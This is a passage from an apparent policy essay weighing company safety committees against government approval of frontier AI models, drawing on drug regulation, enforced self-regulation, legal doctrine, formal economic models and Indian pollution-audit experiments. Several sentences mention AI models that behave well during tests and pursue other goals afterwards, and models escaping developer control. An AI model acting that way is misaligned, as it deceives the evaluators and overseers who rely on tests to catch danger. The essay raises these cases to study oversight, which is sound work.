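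Supporters of approval tend not to mention that a company does not collect all the benefits of its model, just as it would not bear all the losses from a disaster. If a release speeds up medical research, patients may gain far more than the company charges, and they would be harmed most if regulators blocked it by mistake. Smith also acknowledges that machine learning expertise is in industry and universities rather than the federal government, and he thinks speed may be the most important quality a regulator could have. The gap between private and public losses is a strong reason for a public standard with penalties, but a weaker one for requiring a permit before every release, because the case for permits also depends on whether officials can judge each model in time.

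### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Proposals for approval often take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison and defines *approval regulation* as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The testing and the approval decision strengthen each other. A firm that needs permission runs more tests than it would choose to and follows the regulator's methods. A drug company with other products on the way also has reason to behave well, since it will need the same regulator's approval again. This incentive would probably work on frontier developers too, because they release new models often.

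The comparison with drug regulation is weakest on measurement. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, have standard ways to detect it and can estimate its probability from trials on many patients. AI testers can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe this way, because they can't run repeated trials of a model's effect on the world. They rely heavily on *red-teaming*, deliberately attacking a model to find its faults, and they mostly find the kinds of fault they thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell recall that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn to behave better during a test than in use.

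An approved model is also harder to define than an approved drug. A drug is a particular molecule, but customers can retrain a model on new data or connect it to other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. Requiring approval for every change would bring the regulator more applications than it could handle, but if no changes needed approval, the approved version would soon be one that people no longer used. A drug that fails its trials can be stored with little risk, whereas someone could steal a failed model and run it.

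The regulator may also struggle to see what AI developers are doing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send regulators hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers face nothing similar. Even the FDA has trouble once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years their makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises of further research. Frontier AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because training the largest models takes huge data centres that are difficult to hide and that only a few companies can afford. Cheaper training methods, or laboratories in countries with weaker rules, could erode this advantage.

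Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The FDA's powers grew slowly. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market but not keep them off it, review before sale came in the 1930s, and makers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Better tests and a few crises made each step possible. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the stricter system, contrary to the usual fear of a race to the bottom. A government could also regulate AI in stages, starting with reporting and management rules and adding approval once it had learned what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the danger that the first severe accident might be hard to recover from.

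A committee would face most of these obstacles too. Directors have no better measure of catastrophic risk than officials do, and their red-teamers are no more imaginative. A committee can handle changes to a model more easily, because it can ask to review anything and does not need a legal definition of "new". Uncertainty about the danger is therefore a weak reason to prefer a committee, although people often cite it.

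### Enforced self-regulation

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a way to combine the two bodies long before frontier AI. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, was looking for a better way to control corporate crime. His scheme works in five steps:

1. Each company writes its own rules.
2. The government ratifies them or sends them back.
3. Once the government has ratified a rule, breaking it is an offence.
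4. The company sets up an internal compliance group, which monitors whether staff follow the rules and recommends discipline for those who do not.
5. If management ignores the group, the head of compliance has a legal duty to tell the regulator, which can take the company to court.

A developer might write a rule that it will not release a model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon unless the safeguards survive four weeks of attack by outside testers. The Department of Commerce might require six weeks instead of four before ratifying the rule. Months later, testers break the safeguards of a new model in the fifth week, and the safety committee tells management to wait. If management waits, no official needs to get involved. If it releases the model anyway, the committee's chair must report this, and the department can prosecute. The department would have to prove only that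 the company had broken its ratified rule, not that the model was dangerous.

This division of labour addresses speed and expertise, because the people who know the technology draft the rules and the slow public argument about acceptable risk takes place before a launch date is at stake. California's SB 53 already contains part of the scheme, a binding framework that the developer writes, but the state does not ratify it. OpenAI's conditions include another part, the committee's veto, without public approval of the thresholds.

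Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* discusses partial forerunners in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals, examines the scheme's weaknesses at some length, and ends by considering how to mix it with other strategies. The common objection that officials would have to read a separate rulebook for every company matters less in an industry with a handful of frontier developers. Rules can also go out of date between ratifications, so a committee would need the authority to stop a model for a danger that no rule mentions, as OpenAI's committee can.

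A more serious weakness is that the committee alerts the regulator only when it disagrees with management. A committee that gives in early, or whose members already think as management does, has nothing to report. The regulator would therefore also have to inspect some of the committee's approvals, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without. Each body may also become less careful because it relies on the other. Still, Carpenter and Ezell note that approval exists alongside liability, professional standards and self-regulation in many industries, so choosing one does not logically rule out the rest.

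### Who authorised the committee to accept the risk?

Unlike a model's customers, the people who would die in an epidemic started with its help have not agreed to any terms. A committee that decides a one-in-a-million chance of such an epidemic is acceptable is therefore making a political choice on their behalf.

Regulators are not elected either, but the law attaches conditions to their power. An American agency normally has to give reasons for its decisions, a court can review them, and elected politicians can change the agency's leaders or its mandate. None of these conditions apply to a company's committee unless the law that creates it includes them. That law could require the committee to publish its reasons for considering the remaining danger acceptable, without the details that would help an attacker. It could also let a court or an attorney general remove a director who neglected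 the job. An appeals process is harder to design, because a developer has a strong reason to appeal a decision to stop a release, but people inside the company have little reason to appeal a decision to allow one. An outside tester or a worried employee would need the right to ask a regulator to review the decision, with enough time before the launch for the review to affect it.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write from experience as members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they argue that a private overseer of AI should have funding that the company cannot take back and binding powers over specific decisions. Its members should serve fixed, staggered terms, come from many parts of the world and lose their seats only for misconduct or a similar cause.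 The overseer should publish its reasons and judge the company by standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board, but object that its governing agreement is secret, that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it.

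The Oversight Board has reportedly issued more than 200 binding decisions, and by the Board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of its 300-odd recommendations at least in part. This record shows that a company can accept being overruled by a private body on individual posts, where a mistake is usually small and reversible. A company might resist much harder if the decision concerned its main product.

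The conditions also conflict with each other. A body that chooses its own members and that nobody can easily dismiss is as independent of the public as it is of the company. Publishing its reasons lets people criticise a bad decision but not change it. Yoshino and Lemos consider legislation necessary but too slow to do the job alone, and they do not offer private oversight as a replacement for it.

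Defenders of the committee can fairly answer that private firms already impose risks on strangers. An airline, for example, decides whether a particular aircraft is fit to fly without consulting people on the ground. Defenders can add that Congress would have authorised any committee it mandated. But public officials set the safety standard the airline must meet, and they can ground its fleet. The objection is therefore strongest against a committee that applies the company's own standard and makes the final decision, and much weaker where a public body sets the acceptable level of risk and can reverse the committee's decision.

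### What American law allows

American courts also have a doctrine on giving public power to private bodies, though it addresses a somewhat different concern. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working conditions for the rest. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that pays for telephone and internet service in places such as rural areas. The Federal Communications Commission requires telecommunications companies to contribute, and it relies on a private non-profit to estimate how much the fund will need. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The non-profit had only an advisory role, and the Commission kept the power to decide.

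A safety committee that rules only on its own company's models would probably not run into this doctrine, because it governs nobody else's business. A committee of rival developers with a vote on each other's releases would be much more like the coal producers. Private verifiers fall somewhere between. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would warn the Secretary of Commerce, who would then decide, and the 2025 ruling makes that the legally safest arrangement. A law that gave a verifier the final veto would be riskier. It is less clear how closely an agency must supervise a private body that enforces rules, and before the 2025 ruling federal appeals courts had disagreed about one that polices horse racing. The doctrine protects businesses from private rulers, but it doesn't help the stranger in the epidemic, because it barely addresses companies that accept a danger on other people's behalf.

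Government approval faces the opposite legal risk, that a court will treat it as censorship. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the view that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, probably covers training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. This view rests partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which an academic successfully challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence to publish his encryption program. The precedent is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

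If releasing a model counts as speech, an approval rule would be a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with four safeguards: clear standards for approval and refusal, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts don't require these safeguards for rules that regulate only when, where or how people speak, regardless of what they say.

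Much would then depend on what the safety tests examine, because a rule about whether a model can break out of its developer's computers is arguably about conduct, while a rule about whether it will explain how to make a pathogen concerns the content of its answers. The government would have to show that a content rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect a court to find the risk of biological weapons more convincing than the risk of a model escaping human control, which some judges may consider too speculative.

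The four safeguards conflict with some of what many safety advocates want from approval. The fourth puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer. Prompt decisions also leave less time for testing. An approval law might therefore survive in court only in a weaker form than its sponsors intended. Mark and Scher see slow administrative procedure as a larger obstacle than free speech, and they think an agency would need a new act of Congress before it could start. A committee avoids most of these problems, since a company that declines to publish its own model has not censored anyone. This gives a legislature that fears years of litigation a practical reason, unrelated to safety, to prefer the committee.

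### Capture on both sides

Each side in this dispute tends to describe capture as the other side's problem. Independent directors usually owe their seats to the company, which also pays them and supplies the information they read. A director who blocks a launch may not be reappointed, and a committee with a legal veto can do little with it if management decides which test results the committee sees. Reserved seats, fixed terms and direct access to staff would help, but the committee would still meet inside a company where nearly everyone else wants the launch to go ahead.

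A regulator's staffing also makes it dependent on the industry. Most people who can evaluate a frontier model could earn far more at a developer, and officials may hope to work for one later. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise is easier to capture because it has to rely on the companies to explain the technology. Their remedies include waiting periods before officials may join companies they regulated, rotating staff between posts, and giving a role to independent experts and a wide range of interest groups.

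An administration could also use approval politically, to reward a friendly developer or punish one that had criticised it, and its reasons would be hard to check if they involved secret capabilities. Cato sees the same danger in the Accord, which does not define the government's powers over the companies, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. An approval law with clear standards and access to a court might restrain officials better than a vague voluntary agreement.

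Approval can also protect established companies even if no one corrupts the regulator. If an application cost $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the application, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Developers that officials already know and trust may also get faster answers. Smith warns that heavy rules could lock in a few powerful companies, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would exempt small developers by setting a high threshold, for example $1 billion a year in spending on AI research. That would remove the burden but, like the spending thresholds in the bills, would leave out cheaply built models. Private rules can favour incumbents too. As Cato points out, smaller developers had no part in writing the Accord, yet courts might one day treat it as the standard for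 the whole industry.

The number of overseers also matters. A captured regulator could let through every developer's dangerous models, while a captured committee affects only one company. But one reckless release may be enough for a disaster. If each of six committees independently had a one-in-ten chance of capture, the chance that at least one would be captured would be about 47%, compared with 10% for a single, equally vulnerable regulator. In practice the committees would not be independent, because they would all face the same competitive pressure, and nobody knows whether one in ten is realistic for either kind of body.

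Requiring both a committee and a regulator forces a developer to win over two bodies only if the regulator has its own source of information. If the regulator relies on the committee's reports, a developer that controls the committee also controls what the regulator knows.

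## What formal models say about one reviewer or two

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a second reviewer has its own source of information. Suppose developers finish 100 frontier models, 10 of which are too dangerous to release. An internal safety committee misses 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. A public regulator is stricter, missing 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly stopping 15% of the safe ones.

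The committee alone would make 4 mistaken releases and 9 mistaken stops, while the regulator alone would make 3 mistaken releases and 13.5 mistaken stops. If a model needs permission from both, the number of mistakes depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same models.

If the committee's and the regulator's errors are independent, the regulator misses 30% of the 4 dangerous models that the committee cleared, which leaves 1.2 mistaken releases. But only 76.5% of safe models now pass both reviews (85% of 90%), so 21.15 of the 90 safe models are wrongly stopped.

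If their errors overlap as far as possible, the committee also misses every dangerous model that the regulator misses, and the regulator would also stop every safe model that the committee stops. Together they make 3 mistaken releases and 13.5 mistaken stops, the same as the regulator would make alone.

Two reviewers who look for different dangers can also catch more dangerous models than two whose errors are independent. A regulator with secret intelligence about biological weapons might catch exactly the models that a committee of software experts misses. In the best case, no dangerous model would get past both. But if they also never wrongly stopped the same safe model, together they would hold back 22.5 safe models.

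| Who must give permission | Mistaken releases | Mistaken stops |
|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 4 | 9 |
| Regulator alone | 3 | 13.5 |
| Both, errors overlap as far as possible | 3 | 13.5 |
| Both, independent errors | 1.2 | 21.15 |
| Both, errors never coincide | 0 | 22.5 |

### When a second reviewer is worth having

Adding an independent regulator to the committee prevents 2.8 mistaken releases and causes 12.15 more mistaken stops. The addition is therefore worthwhile if a mistaken release is more than 12.15/2.8, or about 4.3, times as bad as a mistaken stop. If the regulator's errors overlap with the committee's, the regulator prevents 1 mistaken release and causes 4.5 more mistaken stops, so the break-even ratio is 4.5.

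The independent regulator prevents much more harm than the overlapping one, even though the two ratios are very close. If a mistaken release is 100 times as harmful as a mistaken stop, the independent regulator prevents harm equivalent to about 268 mistaken stops, while the overlapping one prevents the equivalent of about 96. Neither figure includes the regulator's budget or the time safe models spend waiting for a decision.

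A regulator that reads only the developer's tests is close to the overlapping case. If nobody at the company tried to make the model attack a power grid, neither the committee nor the regulator will learn from the test report that the model can do this. A more suspicious regulator may still notice a warning sign in the report that the committee ignored. The developer may also choose what goes into the report. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI developers with financial firms that game their stress tests, and warns that developers may have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share.

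Repeating the tests in a government laboratory may help less than it seems. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers AI systems that behave well during tests and pursue other objectives afterwards, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A model that can detect the company's tests may detect the government's too. Developers can also game tests. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a provider with two models that both break the rules passes the regulator's test by mixing them into one that complies. The second reviewer therefore needs different staff and different methods, such as examining how the developer trained the model.

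Some proposals would make the regulator more independent over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first share the results of their own safety tests. Outside bodies such as government AI institutes would later run tests too, perhaps with access to the model's weights, and regulators could eventually decide on release. In the invented example, this greater independence would move the regulator from the third row of the table towards the fourth, with fewer mistaken releases but more mistaken stops.

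### Who decides in practice

The calculation assumes that each reviewer forms its own opinion and acts on it, but a reviewer with a legal veto may do neither. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Its model has a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as the company's management. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first, and each side can put effort into finding out what they would yield.

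If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. If neither finds out, nothing happens. Write *E* for the chance that the principal finds out and *e* for the chance that the agent does. Even when the principal has all formal authority, the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a regulator finds out 20% of the time and a developer 90% of the time. The regulator then uses its own judgment in 20% of cases and approves the developer's proposal in 72%.

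How much this hurts the principal depends on how similar her interests are to the agent's. If the agent's favourite project gives her on average 90% of what her own favourite would, she can expect about 85% of the best possible result, before subtracting the effort she puts in. If it gives her only 30%, she can expect about 42%. A regulator's shortage of experts is therefore a large problem mainly when developers' interests differ substantially from the public's.

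In the main version of Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's favourite project because it never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. A dangerous AI model could leave the public much worse off. In a footnote, they add a project that would cause the principal a loss, which makes her veto useful even when she is uninformed. She can refuse everything until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. A safety case works on the same principle. A reviewer's power to stop a model can therefore make up for some lack of expertise, but not if the reviewer has to take the developer's word for the test results.

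Time also affects who has real authority. When a product has a shorter useful life, each week of review uses up more of its value, so the principal investigates less and more often approves projects without knowing enough to judge them. This is a serious problem for frontier models if competitors overtake them within months. An agent whose project the principal would dislike may gain by proposing it late, although a late proposal can arouse suspicion. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. A safety committee that first sees the test results two days before a launch would be in a similar position.

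A principal who supervises many agents has less time for each. Aghion and Tirole think some overload is good for a firm, because subordinates work harder on new ideas when they expect fewer refusals. That is a reason to leave product design to the developer, but the extra effort does little to help an office whose job is to find dangers the developer overlooked.

Tighter control can also reduce what the agent tells the principal. If their interests differ enough, an agent who fears a refusal withholds information that would help the principal investigate. For the same reason, a developer might tell a government adviser more than it would tell a regulator who could forbid the release. But the model assumes that nobody can require the agent to share this information, whereas an approval law could require developers to share it.

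### Two overseers may each do less

The table also assumes that a reviewer's error rate stays the same when a second reviewer arrives. Aghion and Tirole explain why it may not. If several overseers want the same thing and share the benefit of finding it, each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the effort a review takes rises with the square of the chance of finding a fault, and a single reviewer would choose to find 60% of faults. If two reviewers shared the benefit equally, each would choose to find only about 23%, and together they would find 41%, fewer than the single reviewer. If each cared about the whole benefit, each would find 37.5%, and together they would find 61%, hardly more than the single reviewer. The result depends on how effort rises with thoroughness. Where a little checking takes little effort but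 thorough checking quickly takes a great deal, several reviewers can find much more than one.

Carelessness could cancel the advantage of independent errors. In the table, the committee alone misses 4 of the 10 dangerous models. If adding a regulator made each body careless enough to miss about 63% of them, the pair would also let about 4 through, even with independent errors. The pair would still wrongly stop more safe models than the committee alone, unless both bodies also became more lenient with safe models.

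Giving the reviewers different duties could prevent this. The committee might have to investigate the developer's procedures while the regulator ran its own attacks on the model, so neither could assume the other had done its work.

### Who gathers the evidence and who sets the standard

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an *informer* that pays for research and an *evaluator* that decides on approval. Its main application is drug approval, where the informer is a pharmaceutical company. For frontier AI, the informer would be the developer, and the evaluator could be a regulator or an independent committee.

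The informer profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. As test results come in, both update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. Research stops when the estimate rises to an approval standard or falls so low that the informer gives up.

An evaluator who must decide immediately should approve a product if the chance that it is good exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a good product and L is the loss from a bad one. If a safe AI model benefits the public by 1 unit and a dangerous one harms it by 99 units, the cutoff is 99%.

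Suppose that testing is free and instant, and that 90 of 100 models are safe, as in the first example. If the developer can make one take-it-or-leave-it request for each model, it tests until the evaluator is just willing to approve and then stops. It would get all 90 safe models approved and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones. The public would gain 90 from the safe models and lose 90 from the dangerous ones, leaving it no better off than with no models at all, even though the evaluator was well informed and completely rational. If the evaluator could insist on full evidence, it would approve the 90 safe models and none of the dangerous ones.

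Real testing takes time and money, which changes the comparison. An evaluator that can always ask for another test, and doesn't pay for it, asks for too many. The developer expects this and abandons some models that further testing would have shown to be safe. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the evaluator commits at the start to a more lenient standard, because the developer then has more reason to continue testing.

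Mistaken releases are most common when the developer makes a single request, less common under an announced standard, and least common when the evaluator can always ask for more research. The order is reversed for mistaken stops. If research costs enough, or delay does enough damage, total welfare is highest when the developer has the most authority, because an evaluator ignores the developer's costs and profits.

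This is a respectable argument against a slow regulator in a fast industry. But total welfare in the model weighs a dollar of the developer's profit the same as a dollar of harm to a stranger, and people who oppose leaving the decision to a company may not accept that. The result also holds only if costs are fairly high. A few weeks of red-teaming is probably cheap compared with training a frontier model, so the case for the developer's authority would have to depend mainly on the cost of delay.

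The formal model more strongly supports settling the standard before a launch. Braithwaite's ratified rules would do this, whether a committee or an official applied them. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer that expected repeated renewals of an order might give up on an AI model it could have made safe.

All of this assumes that test results are public, or at least that the developer can prove them and the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. Without that knowledge, a developer could run twenty tests and present the three best. Evaluators may also be less rational than the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a related model in a laboratory experiment where researchers could choose their samples strategically to win approval. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always benefited from being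 able to manipulate the sample.

### A model of approval for AI

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), applies these questions directly to AI. Its model has one developer, many households and two periods. In each period the developer chooses how many people may use its algorithm. Each additional user causes some harm to everybody, for instance through fraud or political polarization, and nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer bears at most one household's share of this harm and is at least as optimistic about the risk as the rest of society.

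Suppose there are 100 million households, each user expects to gain $100, and each additional user causes an expected $150 of harm spread over everyone. Society would be better off if nobody used the algorithm. The developer would bear almost none of the $150, so it would release the algorithm to everyone.

Economists' usual remedy, a tax on the harm, works perfectly if the developer pays after damage happens and agrees with the regulator about the risk. But a developer that expects no damage expects no tax, so it releases the algorithm. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects. To get that tax exactly right, it would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

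Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two steps. If the regulator expects the benefits to exceed the harm, it permits a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the algorithm to a test group and, after seeing the results, either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. This achieves the best outcome in the model without anyone needing to know what the developer really believes.

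The model also gives the size of the test group. Let N be the population, κ the number of users that makes a test certain to produce information, and α a number between 0 and 1 that describes how the chance of learning grows with the group. The regulator should allow

κ × (αΛN/κ)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

users, up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ compares the expected later benefit per person from an informed decision with the expected net harm from one more user now. If N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01, the limit is 250,000 users, and the test has a 50% chance of producing information. A more optimistic developer whose own Λ was 0.02 would want to test on a million people.

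The two steps also work when the developer can pay for damage only up to its sales revenue. A tax charged after the damage fails in that case, even if everyone agrees about the risk. This supports the earlier argument that lawsuits cannot deter a company from risking more damage than it can pay for.

Still, Guerreiro and colleagues evaluate every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is correct, some of the regulator's stops will be mistakes, but they will count as successes in the model. They also assume that the regulator costs nothing to run and decides on time, and they mention regulatory capture as a significant risk but leave it out of their equations. Their result does not require a government office, because a committee would set the same limits if it shared society's beliefs and counted harm to everyone. The model therefore supports a public standard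 more directly than a public regulator.

In the model, harm also grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test is relatively safe. This assumption fits fraud or polarization much better than biological weapons, since one member of a test group could be enough to start an epidemic. For such dangers, who gets access may matter more than how many people do. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos announced in April 2026, as a real example of testing before wider release.

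Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers early access that excludes attackers and so gives others time to prepare. The best policy can be to withhold a model, stage access to it or release it immediately. A longer period of restricted access is best paired with at least as much liability for harm as a shorter one, because liability can encourage preparation while attackers are still shut out. If delay is costly, a shorter period with only partial liability may be better. A regulator would therefore do better to choose the waiting period and the liability rule together.

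An earlier version of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) summarises a model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a new technology. In the model, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from firms, so it becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations. A regulator could therefore mistakenly block safe AI models more often when developers are racing each other.

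### Unknown odds, irreversible harm and internal use

These formal models need probabilities that nobody has for frontier AI. In the first example, 10 of 100 AI models were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous and the error rates stay the same, an independent regulator is worthwhile only if a mistaken release is at least about 48 times as harmful as a mistaken stop, instead of 4.3 times. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as harmful would want the regulator in both cases, but someone who thinks it is 20 times as harmful would want it only in the first. Carpenter and Ezell call this *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning that people cannot attach reliable odds to the possible harms. Guerreiro and colleagues allow the developer and the regulator to disagree about the odds, but still assume that each can assign them.

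Irreversible harm is also hard to model. Henry and Ottaviani assume that the decision is final, and Guerreiro and colleagues consider a release that nobody can reverse. In that case, their regulator permits the algorithm if the expected benefits are at least as large as the expected harm and forbids it otherwise. But an irreversible decision need not cause irreversible harm. A break-even ratio of 4.3 implies that releasing five safe models on time makes up for releasing one dangerous model. That may be reasonable when the danger is an expensive software failure, but no number of later successes could make up for a disaster that killed everyone.

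*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing towards artificial general intelligence who share the risk of catastrophe. Waiting is worth so little to them that the damage a catastrophe would do doesn't slow the race. The paper proposes that the leading developer deposit a large sum before deployment and get it back only once the deployment has proved safe. A larger deposit raises the developer's threshold for deploying. A developer could lose the deposit for deploying an unsafe system without independent certification, since a penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late. Someone would still have to certify the system, so the deposit improves the developer's incentives but doesn't remove the need for a reviewer.

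Many models also assume compliance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that enforcement is perfect and that large enough fines make a proper audit possible. In practice, an auditor may depend on the developer for its fees, a problem researchers have studied in experiments.

The formal models of Guerreiro and colleagues and of Henry and Ottaviani also leave out internal use, so in both, a product that never reaches users does no harm. But an AI developer that can't get permission to release a model may keep running it for its own research, or may delay asking because the model is more valuable as a secret tool. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal use, when a committee with authority over that use could intervene but a regulator that only approves releases could not.

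Suppose that, in the first example, every dangerous model the reviewers stop stays in use inside the company and does a quarter of the harm that its release would have done. Adding the independent regulator would then prevent the equivalent of 2.1 mistaken releases instead of 2.8, and the break-even ratio would rise from 4.3 to about 5.8. If internal use did as much harm as release, the regulator would cause 12.15 more mistaken stops and prevent no harm.

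## Experiments on inspectors and review boards

A formal model can assume that a reviewer reports what it finds. Four economists tested this assumption for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending other people to measure the same chimneys and drains. They also changed who chose and paid the auditors, which any law on AI auditors must also specify.

### Auditors who no longer depended on the plant

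In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, plant operators, auditors and the regulator all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a full audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

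Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, most of them textile factories. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the old arrangement. The other 233, chosen at random, got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
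2. A central fund paid the auditor a fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if their accuracy was in the top half and as little as 35,000 if it was in the bottom quarter.

The colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. The gap was especially large for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59%. Auditors also put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a number has good reason to pick that range, because the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

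Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and these firms were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the drop was not due to better auditors. A law may therefore be able to get more honest reports from the same people.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the average. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to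 between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. Plants far over the limit cut their pollution most, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator warned of closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. The auditors could not stop a plant from operating themselves. Their reports seem to have mattered because a public body was willing to act on them, which supports the view that private and public oversight complement each other.

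The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the new group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself had an effect, but every auditor in the new group became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have helped much without the remeasurements, since an unchecked auditor could have kept the money and reported as before. A law that copied only the central fund might not get the same result. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

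### Twice as many inspections

The same economists also tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than before.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. One reason is that visits to plants slightly over the limit seldom led to severe action. If one plant in twenty is an extreme polluter,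 100 random visits will find about five of them, while 100 visits by an official whose guesses are right only 15% of the time will find about fifteen.

The regulator was still poorly informed about how much each plant polluted, and the model implies that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. But the regulator's officials knew enough to do much better than chance, which suggests that a regulator with limited expertise can be useful if it can choose what to inspect.

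An approval law that required the same review of every frontier model would take away some of officials' discretion. They would spend as long on a minor update as on a model with an alarming new ability. There are so few frontier developers that officials would probably visit all of them anyway, so they would mostly use their discretion to choose which dangers to test for and how thoroughly.

Discretion also makes regulatory capture easier, since an official who can inspect one company ten times can ignore another. The experiment did not measure favouritism separately. If there was any in Gujarat, it did not cancel the advantage of letting officials choose. But those officials regulated thousands of small and medium-sized plants, none of which had nearly as much political influence as a frontier developer.

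### An invented medical device

Institutional review boards resemble a mandated safety committee more closely than Gujarat's auditors do. In the United States, researchers need a board's approval before they test an experimental drug or medical device on people. Federal rules require a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including one who is not a scientist, and none may have a conflict of interest in the study. Boards were traditionally part of universities, but researchers can also use private, independent ones.

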